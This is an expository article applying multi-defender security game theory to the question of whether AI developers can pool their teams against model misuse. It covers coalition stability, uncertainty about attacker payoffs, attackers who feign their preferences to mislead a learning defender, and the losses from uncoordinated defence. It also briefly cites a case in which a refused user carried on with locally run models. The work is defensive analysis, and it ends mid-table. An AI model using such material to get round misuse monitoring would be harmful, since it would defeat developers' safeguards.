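# Pooling misuse defences among AI developers: stable coalitions when the attacker's payoffs are uncertain

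## The question and the game it is asked in

Companies that develop large AI models employ staff to find and stop people who misuse them, for instance to write malware, run scams or spread propaganda. This work is similar across companies, and the same offenders can turn up at several of them, so developers might stop more misuse by sharing the work. But a developer that expects to do better outside such an arrangement, alone or with a few others, has a reason to leave it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to study whether developers can pool their defences so that no developer or group of developers has a reason to leave. The most relevant models are security games, which researchers first built for a single defender, such as an airport police force, and extended between 2013 and 2022 to several defenders who face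 one attacker.

Developers do meet the same attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it, as part of a wider effort that used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed an actor it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently flagged in a threat report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also says the company was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several models.

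Each developer has a limited number of people to investigate misuse, and a single case takes work. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, establish what the actor was doing, attribute it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use what they learned to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for policy breaches of every kind. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, selected because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment. The number of people who do this work is harder to establish. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate that everyone working on AI safety might fit into one transatlantic airliner, but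 misuse investigators are only some of those people.

### One defender and one attacker

The basic model has one defender, here an AI developer, and one attacker. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) sets out the model in general form and describes its use at Los Angeles International Airport, where a program called ARMOR helped police decide where to put road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs.

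The attacker chooses among several targets. For an AI developer, a target is a misuse route, a way of misusing AI models that the attacker can try and the developer can watch. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) fall into seven areas, any of which could serve as a route: cyber operations, fraud, influence operations, surveillance, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The defender has a number of resources, each of which can guard one target at a time. A resource is a unit of defence, such as a monitoring team or a red team (staff who attack their own company's model to find weaknesses).

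The defender has fewer resources than targets, so it assigns them at random, with odds that it fixes in advance. The coverage of a target, written c, is the probability that a resource is guarding it when the attack comes. No coverage can exceed 1, and their sum cannot exceed the number of resources. The defender can achieve any combination of coverages within those limits. In *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, Mutzari, Gan and Kraus give the example of a defender with two resources who wants to cover three targets with probabilities 0.6, 1 and 0.4. It guards the first and second targets 60 percent of the time, and the second and third the other 40 percent.

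The attacker watches, learns these odds but not the outcome of any particular draw, and then picks the one target with the highest expected payoff. If a resource is there the attack fails, and otherwise it succeeds. Write r for what a successful attack on the target is worth to the attacker and p for what a failed one is worth, with r greater than p. Write R for the defender's payoff when the attack fails and P for its payoff when the attack succeeds, with R greater than P. The expected payoffs from an attack on a target with coverage c are then:

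- attacker: (1 − c)·r + c·p
- defender: c·R + (1 − c)·P

All four numbers can differ from target to target, and the defender's need not be equal and opposite to the attacker's. For example, a fraud that earns a criminal little may badly damage a developer's reputation.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. This order of moves suits security mostly because it is realistic. Monitoring goes on for months, and a patient attacker can probe it before acting; Anthropic reports that persistent actors continuously test its safeguards. Committing first can also benefit the player who does it, as a small game from Korzhyk and colleagues shows. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

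| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player picks Up, which earns it one more than Down whatever the column player does. The column player anticipates this and picks Left, so the row player gets 1. Now suppose the row player can publicly commit to tossing a fair coin between Up and Down. The column player then expects 0.5 from either column, and if it picks Right, the row player gets 2.5 on average. By making Down very slightly more likely than Up, the row player can make Right the strictly better reply and still get almost 2.5 on average. The ability to commit never hurts a leader, since it can always commit to whatever it would have played in the simultaneous game.

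An attacker might lack the means or the patience to observe anything. This matters little for a single defender whose resources each guard one target at a time, because the best coverage to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who observes nothing, as Korzhyk and colleagues proved. The result can fail when the attacker can strike several targets at once. An attacker who sees the coverage does not need to know what the defender values, but the defender has to know r and p to work out its best coverage, and in practice it never knows them exactly.

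Most of what follows uses a small example. Developers A and B have one monitoring team each. There are three misuse routes, such as cyber operations, fraud and influence operations, and each is worth 1 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. If a route's coverage, the probability that it is guarded, is c, the attacker's expected payoff from it is 1 − c. One team alone can cover each route with probability 1/3, which leaves the attacker an expected payoff of 2/3. The team cannot reduce this further, because covering one route more would mean covering another less, and the attacker would choose that one. Two pooled teams can draw lots each day for the one route they leave open, which raises coverage of every route to 2/3 and lowers the attacker's expected payoff to 1/3. If A and B draw lots separately, both teams will sometimes guard the same route, so overall coverage will be lower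 than if they coordinated.

### Level coverage

In the example, every route ends up equally attractive to the attacker, as is usual in security games. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) explains why. If the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defender could move a little coverage to it from the others, and the attacker would still choose it but succeed less often. The defender gains from such shifts until another target becomes equally attractive.

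They picture the result as water in a row of connected tanks, one for each target. Each unit of water is one defensive resource, and the volume in a tank is the coverage of that target. Height represents the attacker's payoff, which falls as the water rises. A tank's floor is at r, the attacker's payoff from an unguarded target, and its brim is at p. The tank is 1/(r − p) wide, so a volume of c raises the surface by c·(r − p), to the attacker's expected payoff of (1 − c)·r + c·p. Because the tanks are connected, the water settles at the same level throughout, and any tank whose floor is above that level stays dry.

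This is level coverage, in which every covered target is equally attractive to the attacker and no uncovered target is more attractive. If the attacker expects u from each covered target, the coverage of a target is (r − u)/(r − p), or zero where that would be negative. In the example with three identical routes, one unit of coverage gives each route 1/3, and two units give each 2/3. If the third route is worth only 0.4 to the attacker when unguarded, one unit is split equally between the first two routes, and an attack on either is then worth 0.5. The third route needs no coverage because it offers only 0.4. With two units, the coverages become 7/9, 7/9 and 4/9, and the attacker expects 2/9 from any of the three.

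Level coverage leaves the attacker indifferent, so the defender's payoff can depend heavily on which of the tied targets the attacker picks. A single defender can influence that choice. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one resource guards three targets that the attacker values equally, at 1 unguarded and 0 guarded. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack on the first, second or third target, and nothing for a failure. Level coverage puts 1/3 on each target. If the defender then reduces coverage of the third target very slightly, the attacker chooses that target, where stopping an attack is worth most, and the defender's expected payoff is almost 1. A defender who ignored the attacker's preferences and equalised its own payoff across the targets would choose coverages of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 and expect only 6/11.

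Two defenders may want to draw the attack to different places. Gan and colleagues had in mind cases such as the US Coast Guard and local police, which independently patrol some of the same ports. All the defenders in their model want every attack to fail, but they differ in how much each target matters to them. In the running example, A might fear fraud most and B influence operations. Both prefer level coverage at 2/3 to level coverage at 1/3, but they still disagree about which route should be very slightly weaker, and this disagreement causes most of the difficulty in pooling.

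### Coalitions and the core

A coalition is a group of defenders who allocate their resources jointly, as if one defender owned them all. The grand coalition contains every defender. To judge whether a coalition will hold together, game theorists use the core, the set of arrangements that no group of players can gain by leaving. Here, a group gains only if every member does.

The core can be empty, and the simplest case is a game of majority voting. Three players have a prize of 1 to divide, and any two of them can take all of it. An equal split gives each player 1/3, but two of them can leave and take 1/2 each. The third player, left with nothing, can then offer one of the pair 0.6 to change sides and keep 0.4. A division is stable only if every pair of players together holds at least 1, since otherwise that pair would leave and take the whole prize. Adding up the conditions for the three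 pairs counts each player twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5. That is more than the prize, so no division is stable.

The instability in this game comes from the strength of pairs, not from cooperation itself. If a pair that left could secure only 2/3 of the prize, the same calculation would give a required total of exactly 1, and the equal split would be stable. Stability among AI developers likewise depends heavily on how well a few of them could do without the rest.

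The security game is harder to analyse than the majority game, partly because its players cannot share their winnings. In the majority game, a player who gains from an arrangement can pay another to accept it. For the security game, Mutzari and colleagues assume non-transferable utility, meaning that the defenders cannot compensate one another with payments. If a joint allocation suits defender A very well but leaves defender B slightly worse off than B would be outside the coalition, A cannot make up the difference. A coalition therefore has no single value to divide, so one has to track each member's payoff separately and cannot settle the game by adding payoffs, the way one can in the majority game.

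A coalition's payoffs also depend on what outsiders do, which economists call an externality. Suppose B leaves the pool and uses its team to cover the first two routes with probability 1/2 each. If A responds by putting its own team on the third route, the attacker chooses one of the first two and succeeds half the time. If A guards the first route instead, the third is undefended and an attack there is certain to succeed. If the third route is the one B fears most, leaving hurts B badly in the second case but may benefit it in the first. We therefore can't tell whether B gains by leaving without specifying how A reacts. The attacker is a further complication because it responds to every regrouping of the defenders but never joins a coalition itself.

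So several defenders may not have a stable arrangement to find. The existing proofs depend on how the remaining defenders are assumed to react when others leave. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) showed that an approximately stable arrangement exists if the remaining defenders retaliate jointly (the alpha-core), but that there may be none if they act separately (the gamma-core).

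Defenders have to infer what the attacker wants from patchy evidence, so a stable arrangement is of little use if a slight misjudgement makes it unstable. This is a serious worry when coverage is level. Suppose A and B cover all three routes at 2/3 because they believe each is worth 1 to the attacker, but the second is really worth 1.01. The attacker then strictly prefers the second route. If a developer cares far more about that route than about the others, this one percent error changes its payoff by much more than one percent. Whether an arrangement stays stable under such errors is a separate problem from whether a stable one exists.

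It is also unclear whether AI developers resemble the defenders in these models. In the models, a coalition directs its members' teams, so A's investigators can guard a route for B. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a looser arrangement. Its six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary agreement since March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

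## 2008 to 2014: One defender who does not know what the attacker wants

Level coverage depends on the attacker's payoffs, so a developer that misjudges them will put too much monitoring on some routes and too little on others. Between 2008 and 2014, researchers developed four ways for a single defender to choose its coverage when it is unsure of the payoffs. Others designed methods for learning the payoffs from observed attacks, but an attacker can exploit these methods.

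A small example makes the methods easy to compare. A developer has one monitoring team and two misuse routes. A successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker on the first route and v on the second, and the developer knows only that v lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The developer loses 1 if an attack on the first route succeeds and 1.5 if an attack on the second succeeds. If an attack fails, the attacker gains nothing and the developer loses nothing. If the developer covers the first route with probability c, it covers the second with probability 1 − c. The attacker then expects to gain 1 − c by attacking the first route or c·v by attacking the second, and the developer expects to lose 1 − c or 1.5·c, respectively.

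If the developer knew v, it would choose level coverage, here c = 1/(1 + v), and nudge the attacker towards the route where the developer loses less. With v = 0.5, it would cover the first route at 2/3 and expect to lose 1/3. With v = 1.5, it would cover the first route at 0.4 and expect to lose 0.6. If the developer did not know v and assumed the midpoint, v = 1, it would cover both routes at 1/2 and plan for an attack on the first route and a loss of 0.5. But if v is really 1.1, the attacker chooses the second route and the expected loss is 0.75.

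### A prior over attackers

The literature calls a full list of the attacker's payoffs the attacker's type, written θ here. Write V(c, θ) for the defender's expected payoff when it commits to coverage c and an attacker of type θ picks its best target. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, assumed that the defender can list the possible types and give each a probability w(θ), called a prior. The defender then solves:

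- maximise over c: the sum over all θ of w(θ)·V(c, θ)

This is hard to compute because each type may respond to the same coverage differently. Three targets and ten types give 59,049 combinations of responses, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm, DOBSS, avoids listing the combinations by describing each type's response separately within a single optimisation problem. In a simulated patrol of two houses with 14 types of robber, two older methods needed about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS needed less than 0.1 seconds. The ARMOR program at Los Angeles airport used DOBSS.

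Fourteen types are still few if v could be any number in a range. In 2011, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe let each payoff follow a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. The probability that a target is attacked is then the probability that a randomly drawn attacker likes it best. They could not solve this game exactly. Their most successful approximation draws thousands of sample attackers and adds coverage in small steps, each time where it helps the defender most.

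The two-route case can be solved by hand. Suppose every v between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely. The attacker chooses the first route if v is below (1 − c)/c, which happens with probability (1 − c)/c − 0.5 as long as c is between 0.4 and 2/3. The expected loss is then 1/c + 5.25·c − 4, which is lowest at c ≈ 0.436.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested the shortcut of replacing each distribution with its mean. They generated games with five targets and one resource, 100 for each level of uncertainty, and scored every coverage against 100,000 sampled attackers. The shortcut did very badly, often worse than covering all targets equally. Four of their approximate methods did much better, and on any one game their payoffs of about 4 were almost always within 0.05 of each other. The sampled attackers came from the same distributions that the methods had been given, so the experiment shows how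 much a defender loses by ignoring known uncertainty, but not how much it loses by having the wrong prior.

### Worst cases and regret

A developer may have no good basis for a prior. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, ask only for a range for each payoff, and protect the defender against the worst type that fits the ranges:

- maximise over c: the minimum over θ of V(c, θ)

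Under a given coverage, the attacker's expected payoff at each target lies within a range. The attacker can be sure of getting at least the highest of the lower ends, so it might attack any target whose upper end reaches that level. The defender wants to maximise its lowest payoff across those targets. The algorithm guesses a payoff to guarantee and works out the coverage needed. Each target needs enough coverage either to give the defender the guessed payoff if it is attacked or to ensure that no attacker with payoffs in the ranges would choose it, whichever takes less. The algorithm then raises its guess if the defender has the resources for the total coverage, and lowers it otherwise. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a standard exact method took for 300.

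For the two routes the answer is c = 0.4. The attacker then gains 0.6 from the first route and between 0.2 and 0.6 from the second, so the second is never better, and the developer expects to lose 0.6 whatever v is. With less coverage on the first route, the developer would lose more there, and with more coverage, an attacker with v = 1.5 would switch to the second route and cause a larger loss.

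This caution can greatly reduce the defender's payoff. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one resource and three targets, where the defender knows only that the attacker's payoffs lie in the same wide ranges for all three. On the first target, the defender gets −7 from a successful attack and −6 from a failed one, so guarding it achieves little. The corresponding payoffs are −6 and 5 on the second target, and −5 and 3 on the third. The worst-case solution nevertheless puts the whole resource on the first target. If the attacker then chooses the second, the defender gets −6, when guarding that target would have given it 5.

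That difference of 11 is the defender's regret, the gap between what it got and what it could have got had it known the attacker's type. Nguyen and colleagues propose making the largest possible regret as small as possible:

- minimise over c: the maximum over θ of [best possible payoff against θ − V(c, θ)]

In their example this spreads coverage over the targets at 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and the largest regret falls from 11 to 6.2.

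In the two-route case, the developer can regret its choice in two situations. If v is 0.5, the attacker takes the first route and the developer loses 1 − c when it could have lost 1/3, so its regret is 2/3 − c. If v is just high enough to make the second route more attractive, the developer loses 1.5·c. It could have kept the attacker on the first route by shifting a tiny amount of coverage, and lost only 1 − c, so its regret is 2.5·c − 1. The larger regret is smallest when the two regrets are equal, at c = 10/21, or about 0.476.

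| How the developer chooses | Coverage of first route | Coverage of second route | Expected loss if every v is equally likely | Largest expected loss for any v | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume v = 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Uniform prior | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.583 | 0.655 | 0.230 |
| Worst case | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.267 |
| Minimax regret | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.190 |

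Each of the three methods does best on the criterion it optimises. The differences in coverage are modest, but a developer using the worst-case method loses 0.6 even to an attacker with v = 0.5, against whom it could have lost only 1/3. A developer that could not survive a large loss might accept that, but one that trusts its estimate of how likely each v is has little reason to. The worst-case method has a more basic problem when there are several defenders, because, as Mutzari and colleagues point out, the worst case for one defender may be good for another.

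A defender can also use regret to decide which payoffs to investigate. Nguyen and colleagues have the defender ask an expert whether the attacker's payoffs on one target lie above or below the middle of their ranges, then recompute and ask again. Picking questions by how much they might reduce regret worked significantly faster than picking at random when there were 20 targets, but the method of picking made little difference with five. A developer using this approach would study the routes where a better estimate could change its coverage, which may not be the ones it knows least about.

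### Attackers who choose imperfectly

The methods so far assume that the attacker always picks its best target. Under quantal response, a model from experimental economics, the attacker makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If a target t offers the attacker an expected payoff of A(t), the probability of an attack on it is:

- q(t) = e^(λ·A(t)) / the sum of e^(λ·A(k)) over all targets k

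λ measures how reliably the attacker chooses the better option. If two routes offer it payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the better one 50 percent of the time when λ = 0, 73 percent when λ = 5 and 98 percent when λ = 20. The defender chooses the coverage that maximises the sum, over all t, of q(t) times its own expected payoff on t. *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) gave two algorithms for this, one of which the US Coast Guard used to plan patrols in the port of Boston.

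The evidence for the model comes from experiments in which people play security games. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang et al., 2011) reported that new methods based on quantal response and on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks, did better against human players than the leading earlier method. Professional criminals may behave differently from these players because they have more at stake and more time to think.

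A defender using quantal response still needs to know the attacker's payoffs and must also estimate λ, but errors do less damage. With λ = 5, misjudging the better route's 0.6 by 0.01 changes the probability of an attack there by about one percentage point, whereas an attacker who always picks the best target can switch targets over a difference that small. Allowing for the attacker's mistakes can also have much the same effect as a prior. If the developer in the two-route case assumes v = 1 and λ = 5, its best coverage of the first route is about 0.43, almost the same as under the uniform prior. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a combined approach, a version of minimax regret for protecting wildlife from poachers whose payoffs are uncertain and who choose imperfectly.

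### Learning from attacks, and being misled

A defender that faces the same attacker many times could try to learn the attacker's payoffs. In the two-route case, the developer can start by covering each route at 1/2. The attacker will then choose the second route if v is above 1 and the first if v is below 1. If v is below 1, the developer can next cover the first route at 4/7 to test whether v is above 0.75. Continuing this way halves the range of possible values with each attack, so after ten attacks the developer knows v to within about 0.001.

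Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala published a learning method of this kind for Stackelberg games in 2009. The number of attacks the defender must observe grows with the number of ways it can deploy its resources, which is a problem in security games because ten teams can guard fifty targets in more than ten billion ways. In 2014 Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia found a method for security games that needs far fewer attacks and no prior information about the attacker.

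Both methods assume that the attacker responds honestly, meaning that it always attacks the target it likes best. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can gain by responding as though its payoffs were different. Suppose v is really 0.5. If the attacker responds honestly, the developer learns this, and the attacker's expected payoff is 1/3. If it instead attacks as though v were 1.5, the developer settles on coverages of 0.4 for the first route and 0.6 for the second. The attacker then takes the first route, as an attacker with v = 1.5 also might. This raises both the attacker's expected payoff and the developer's expected loss from 1/3 to 0.6.

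These are the same coverages that the worst-case method gave without any learning. Gan and colleagues explained this match by proving that an attacker free to imitate any type can never do better than to lead the defender to its maximin strategy, the coverage that is best if the attacker picks whichever target hurts the defender most. Whatever type the attacker imitates, the defender will not accept less than the maximin strategy guarantees it. The target that the attacker hits must therefore have at least as much coverage as that guarantee requires, which limits what the attacker can gain there. In the two-route case, the developer never accepts an expected loss above 0.6, so the first route always has coverage of at least 0.4 when the attacker hits it, and the attacker can never get more than 0.6 from it.

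They propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule for what it will do after learning each possible type. The developer could announce that if it learns v = 1.5, it will cover the second route at 0.59 instead of 0.6. An attacker with v = 1.5 would then strictly prefer the second route. An attacker with a true v of 0.5 that is pretending to have v = 1.5 would have to attack there too to keep up the pretence, and would get only about 0.2, less than the 1/3 it would have got by being honest. Against a genuine attacker with v = 1.5, the developer's expected loss rises only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.615.

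Gan and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy when the defender can list the possible attacker types, and tested it on random games, typically with 50 targets, 10 resources and 100 types. They scored each policy by the defender's payoff as a share of its payoff against an honest attacker. When all types were random, ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's payoff very little. When the list also included a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, ignoring manipulation reduced the payoff a lot, and the best policy sometimes recovered almost all of the loss. Such an attacker is plausible in security, so the second result is probably more relevant.

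The remedy works only if the attacker keeps acting on its fake payoffs after the learning ends. Gan and colleagues assume that it does, because a sudden change would reveal the deception. That assumption is reasonable for a fraudster who wants to keep working for months, but an attacker who needs only one large success can drop the pretence for that attack. Planning the deception is not hard either. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved that in several kinds of learning the follower (here, the attacker) can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly so, even when it has infinitely many to choose from.

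A defender that never stops learning is vulnerable as well. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of two types of attackers, ordered so that the defender's past observations keep misleading it. The defender's total regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average result stays below what it could have achieved.

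## 2013 to 2018: What defenders lose by acting separately

A single defender can lose by misjudging the attacker. Several defenders can also lose by failing to coordinate or because they want different things. Researchers first studied these added losses in models where everyone knows the attacker's payoffs. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues began with coordination, in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (2013). To measure the loss from poor coordination alone, they gave every defender the same payoffs, which ruled out conflicting interests.

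### Separate draws

In the running example, pooling gives each of the three misuse routes a coverage of 2/3. If A and B draw lots separately, they lose some of that coverage, and the amount depends on how they divide the work. If each team is equally likely to guard any of the three routes, a given route is left unguarded with probability (2/3)², or 4/9, so its coverage is 5/9, or about 0.556.

A and B do better if they specialise. Suppose A's team guards fraud with probability a and cyber operations the rest of the time, while B's team guards influence operations with probability a and cyber operations the rest of the time. Fraud and influence operations then each have a coverage of a. Cyber operations are open only when both teams are elsewhere, which happens with probability a², so their coverage is 1 − a². The attacker will choose the route with the lowest coverage, so A and B should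 make all three equal:

- a = 1 − a², which gives a = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

| How A and B allocate their teams | Chance that both guard the same route | Coverage of each route | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Separate draws, specialised | 0.146 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Separate draws, spread evenly | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

In Jiang and colleagues' version of the example, each team can reach only the two routes it guards here. Letting either team guard any route would not help, because separate draws could still achieve at most 0.618.

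Specialising recovers more than half of the difference between even spreading and pooling. It is also easier to arrange, because A and B have to agree only once on who concentrates on what, whereas pooled teams have to coordinate every draw.

### The price of miscoordination

To compare such losses across games, Jiang and colleagues divided the defenders' best payoff with pooled resources by their best payoff with separate draws. They first shifted all payoffs so that the worst possible one was zero, since a ratio of negative numbers would mean little. The largest possible ratio in a class of games is the price of miscoordination. In the running example, the ratio is 0.667/0.618, or about 1.08.

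If all targets are identical, the price is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, however many defenders there are. The proof takes the best pooled plan and turns it into one with separate draws. Whenever the pooled plan sends two defenders to the same target, one of them can stand down without reducing coverage. After this change, a target's coverage is simply the sum s of the probabilities c₁, c₂ and so on with which the individual defenders guard it. Now let each defender keep its probabilities but make its own draw. The coverage becomes:

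- 1 − (1 − c₁)·(1 − c₂)·… ≥ 1 − e^(−s)

The inequality holds because 1 − x is at most e^(−x). The defenders therefore keep at least a share (1 − e^(−s))/s of the pooled coverage. This lower bound falls as s rises, but s is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the share is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. With only two defenders, the same approach gives a share of at least 75 percent, so pooled coverage is at most 4/3 of what they achieve separately.

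The price of miscoordination for identical targets is also at least 4/3 if the number of defenders is unlimited. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a row of defenders, each between two targets and able to guard either one, so there is one more target than defenders. Pooled defenders leave only one target open at a time, so coverage approaches 1 as the row gets longer.

Defenders who draw separately cannot give every target a coverage of even 0.75. The defender at one end would have to guard the end target at least 75 percent of the time, because nobody else can, leaving at most 25 percent for the next target. The neighbouring defender would then have to guard that next target at least half the time, because two independent chances of 0.5 give exactly 0.75, leaving at most half its time for the target after that. The same limit applies to each defender down the row, so the last target,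 which only one defender can reach, gets a coverage of at most 0.5.

If developers differ in which targets they can guard, the loss from acting separately has no upper limit. Suppose A can guard only fraud or cyber operations, and B only influence operations or cyber operations. Both developers get 0 from any attack on cyber operations, even a failed one. They each get 9 from a failed attack on either of the other targets and 1 from a successful one. The attacker values cyber operations so highly that only near-certain coverage will keep it away from them.

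If A and B pool their teams, they can toss one coin. On heads, A guards fraud and B guards cyber operations. On tails, A guards cyber operations and B guards influence operations. Cyber operations are then always guarded, the other two routes are each guarded half the time, and the developers get 5 on average. With separate draws, one developer has to stay on cyber operations all the time. The other can reach only one of the remaining routes, so the attacker takes the unguarded one and the developers get 1. Replacing the 9 with a larger number can make the ratio of the pooled result to the separate one arbitrarily large.

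This result depends on which routes each team can guard. If A's team could guard any route, B's could stay on cyber operations while A's tossed a coin between the other two, and they would lose nothing by drawing separately. How much AI developers lose by not coordinating may therefore depend less on how many teams they have than on whether each developer can guard all the routes that matter.

Losses can be much larger outside security games. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) covers any game in which a team with one goal faces one opponent. If each team member has m options, choosing at random separately rather than jointly can divide the team's payoff by m for every member after the first, so three members with ten options each may get only a hundredth of what they could get together. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*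 (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) shows that in games where members send traffic through a network, the factor grows only in proportion to the size of the team. The opponents in those games can slow traffic but cannot block it, so one unlucky choice does not make the whole effort fail.

### Committing one after another

Specialising still requires A and B to talk. Jiang and colleagues defined the price of sequential commitment for defenders who don't. These defenders choose their coverage one after another. Each makes the best choice for the common goal given the earlier choices, as though no other defender would choose later. The price is again the largest ratio of the pooled payoff to the payoff from these sequential choices, and it can depend on the order in which the defenders choose.

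In the running example, A moves first and spreads its team evenly, which is best for a team on its own. B then sees three equally covered routes and does the same. Coverage is 0.556 and the ratio is 1.2. More generally, if the targets are identical and each defender can guard any of them but only one at a time, the ratio is at most 1.58.

The loss from acting separately has no upper limit if one resource can guard several targets at once, as software that screens for several kinds of misuse might. Take two defenders and 18 identical targets in two groups of nine. Each defender can guard either all nine targets in its home group or any single target in the other group. If each stays at home, all 18 targets have full coverage. But the defender who commits first expects an attack on any target it leaves open, so it divides its time equally among its ten options, which gives each target a coverage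 of 0.1. The second defender does the same, so no target's coverage exceeds 0.2, and the ratio of coordinated to uncoordinated coverage is at least 5. The ratio grows with the size of the groups. The defenders could avoid the entire loss by agreeing in one conversation to stay at home, without coordinating any random draws.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated two defenders with one patrol boat each on a map of the port of Boston. Each boat leaves its base, checks as many targets as it can within a time limit and returns. For each time limit, they drew 100 random sets of payoffs and averaged the ratios. The table gives the highest of these averages.

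| Payoffs in the simulated port | Best separate draws | Sequential commitment in the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Similar for all targets | 1.038 | 1.749 |
| Some shared targets far more valuable to the attacker | 1.434 | 3.347 |

A ratio of 3.347 means that the defenders get only 30 percent of what they could get by pooling. However, the payoffs behind that figure were modelled on the example in which the ratio has no upper limit, so it shows what can happen in a port with that weakness, not what is typical. The figures of 1.038 and 1.749 are more informative about ordinary ports, and suggest that defenders who plan together lose little by drawing separately and that most of the loss comes from not planning together. The losses also depended on how much the patrols overlapped, and were small when the time limit was short and the boats rarely reached the same targets.

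Jiang and colleagues thought sequential commitment was the more realistic assumption, though perhaps still too optimistic. They also doubted that organisations as independent as the New York Police Department and the Coast Guard would ever let someone else schedule their patrols. They suggested looking for a weaker form of coordination that would avoid most of the loss.

### Defenders with their own targets

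Lou and Vorobeychik dropped the assumption that defenders share a goal in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* (2015). In their simplest model, each of n defenders owns one target and loses L if an attack on it succeeds. It loses nothing from attacks on other defenders' targets. For an AI developer, such a target would be a misuse route through its own model. Defenders buy coverage instead of allocating a fixed number of teams, paying f to cover a target fully and proportionally less to cover it partially. The attacker picks the target with the lowest coverage, or one at random if several are tied.

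Suppose every defender chooses the same coverage c, below 1. Each has a 1/n chance of suffering the attack, so it expects to lose (1 − c)·L/n in addition to the c·f it pays for coverage. Any defender can avoid the attack by raising its coverage slightly above everyone else's, at almost no cost, so equal coverage below 1 is not stable. Unequal coverage is not stable either, because a defender with more than the lowest coverage could save money by reducing it slightly without attracting the attacker. The only possible equilibrium is therefore full coverage by every defender.

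When every target is fully covered, a defender that cuts back is certain to be attacked. If it gives up a tenth of its coverage, it saves f/10 and expects to lose L/10. As long as L is at least f, it has no reason to cut back, and full coverage of every target is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no defender can gain by changing its own.

The defenders over-protect because there is only one attack. They would lose L in total with no coverage, but they lose n·f with full coverage. If f = 1 and L = 3, six defenders lose 6 in equilibrium and sixty lose 60, when either group could have lost only 3. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total loss in equilibrium to the smallest total loss the group could arrange. Here it is n·f/L whenever L is between f and n·f, so it grows without limit as defenders join.

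If L is less than f, there is no equilibrium. Defenders keep raising their coverage above one another's until it costs more than a successful attack would, and then one gives up and accepts the attack. The others can then cut their coverage to almost nothing, and the cycle repeats. Lou and Vorobeychik found that the most nearly stable choice is for every defender to set coverage at L/f, where a defender can still gain L·(f − L)/(f·n) by changing. The price of anarchy there is n + 1 − L/f, which also grows with n. Defenders who own m targets each behave similarly, but full coverage is an equilibrium only if L is at least m·f, because a defender that gives up saves the cost of covering all its targets and still suffers only one attack.

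In their most general model, the price of anarchy usually tends to a constant as the number of defenders grows. It grows without limit only in the special case where a target that nobody attacks is worth exactly zero to its owner. The reason is easiest to see if every target also costs its owner 1 in upkeep, whether or not anyone attacks it:

| Defenders | Upkeep per target | Total loss in equilibrium | Smallest possible total loss | Price of anarchy | Avoidable loss |
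|---|---|---|---|---|---|
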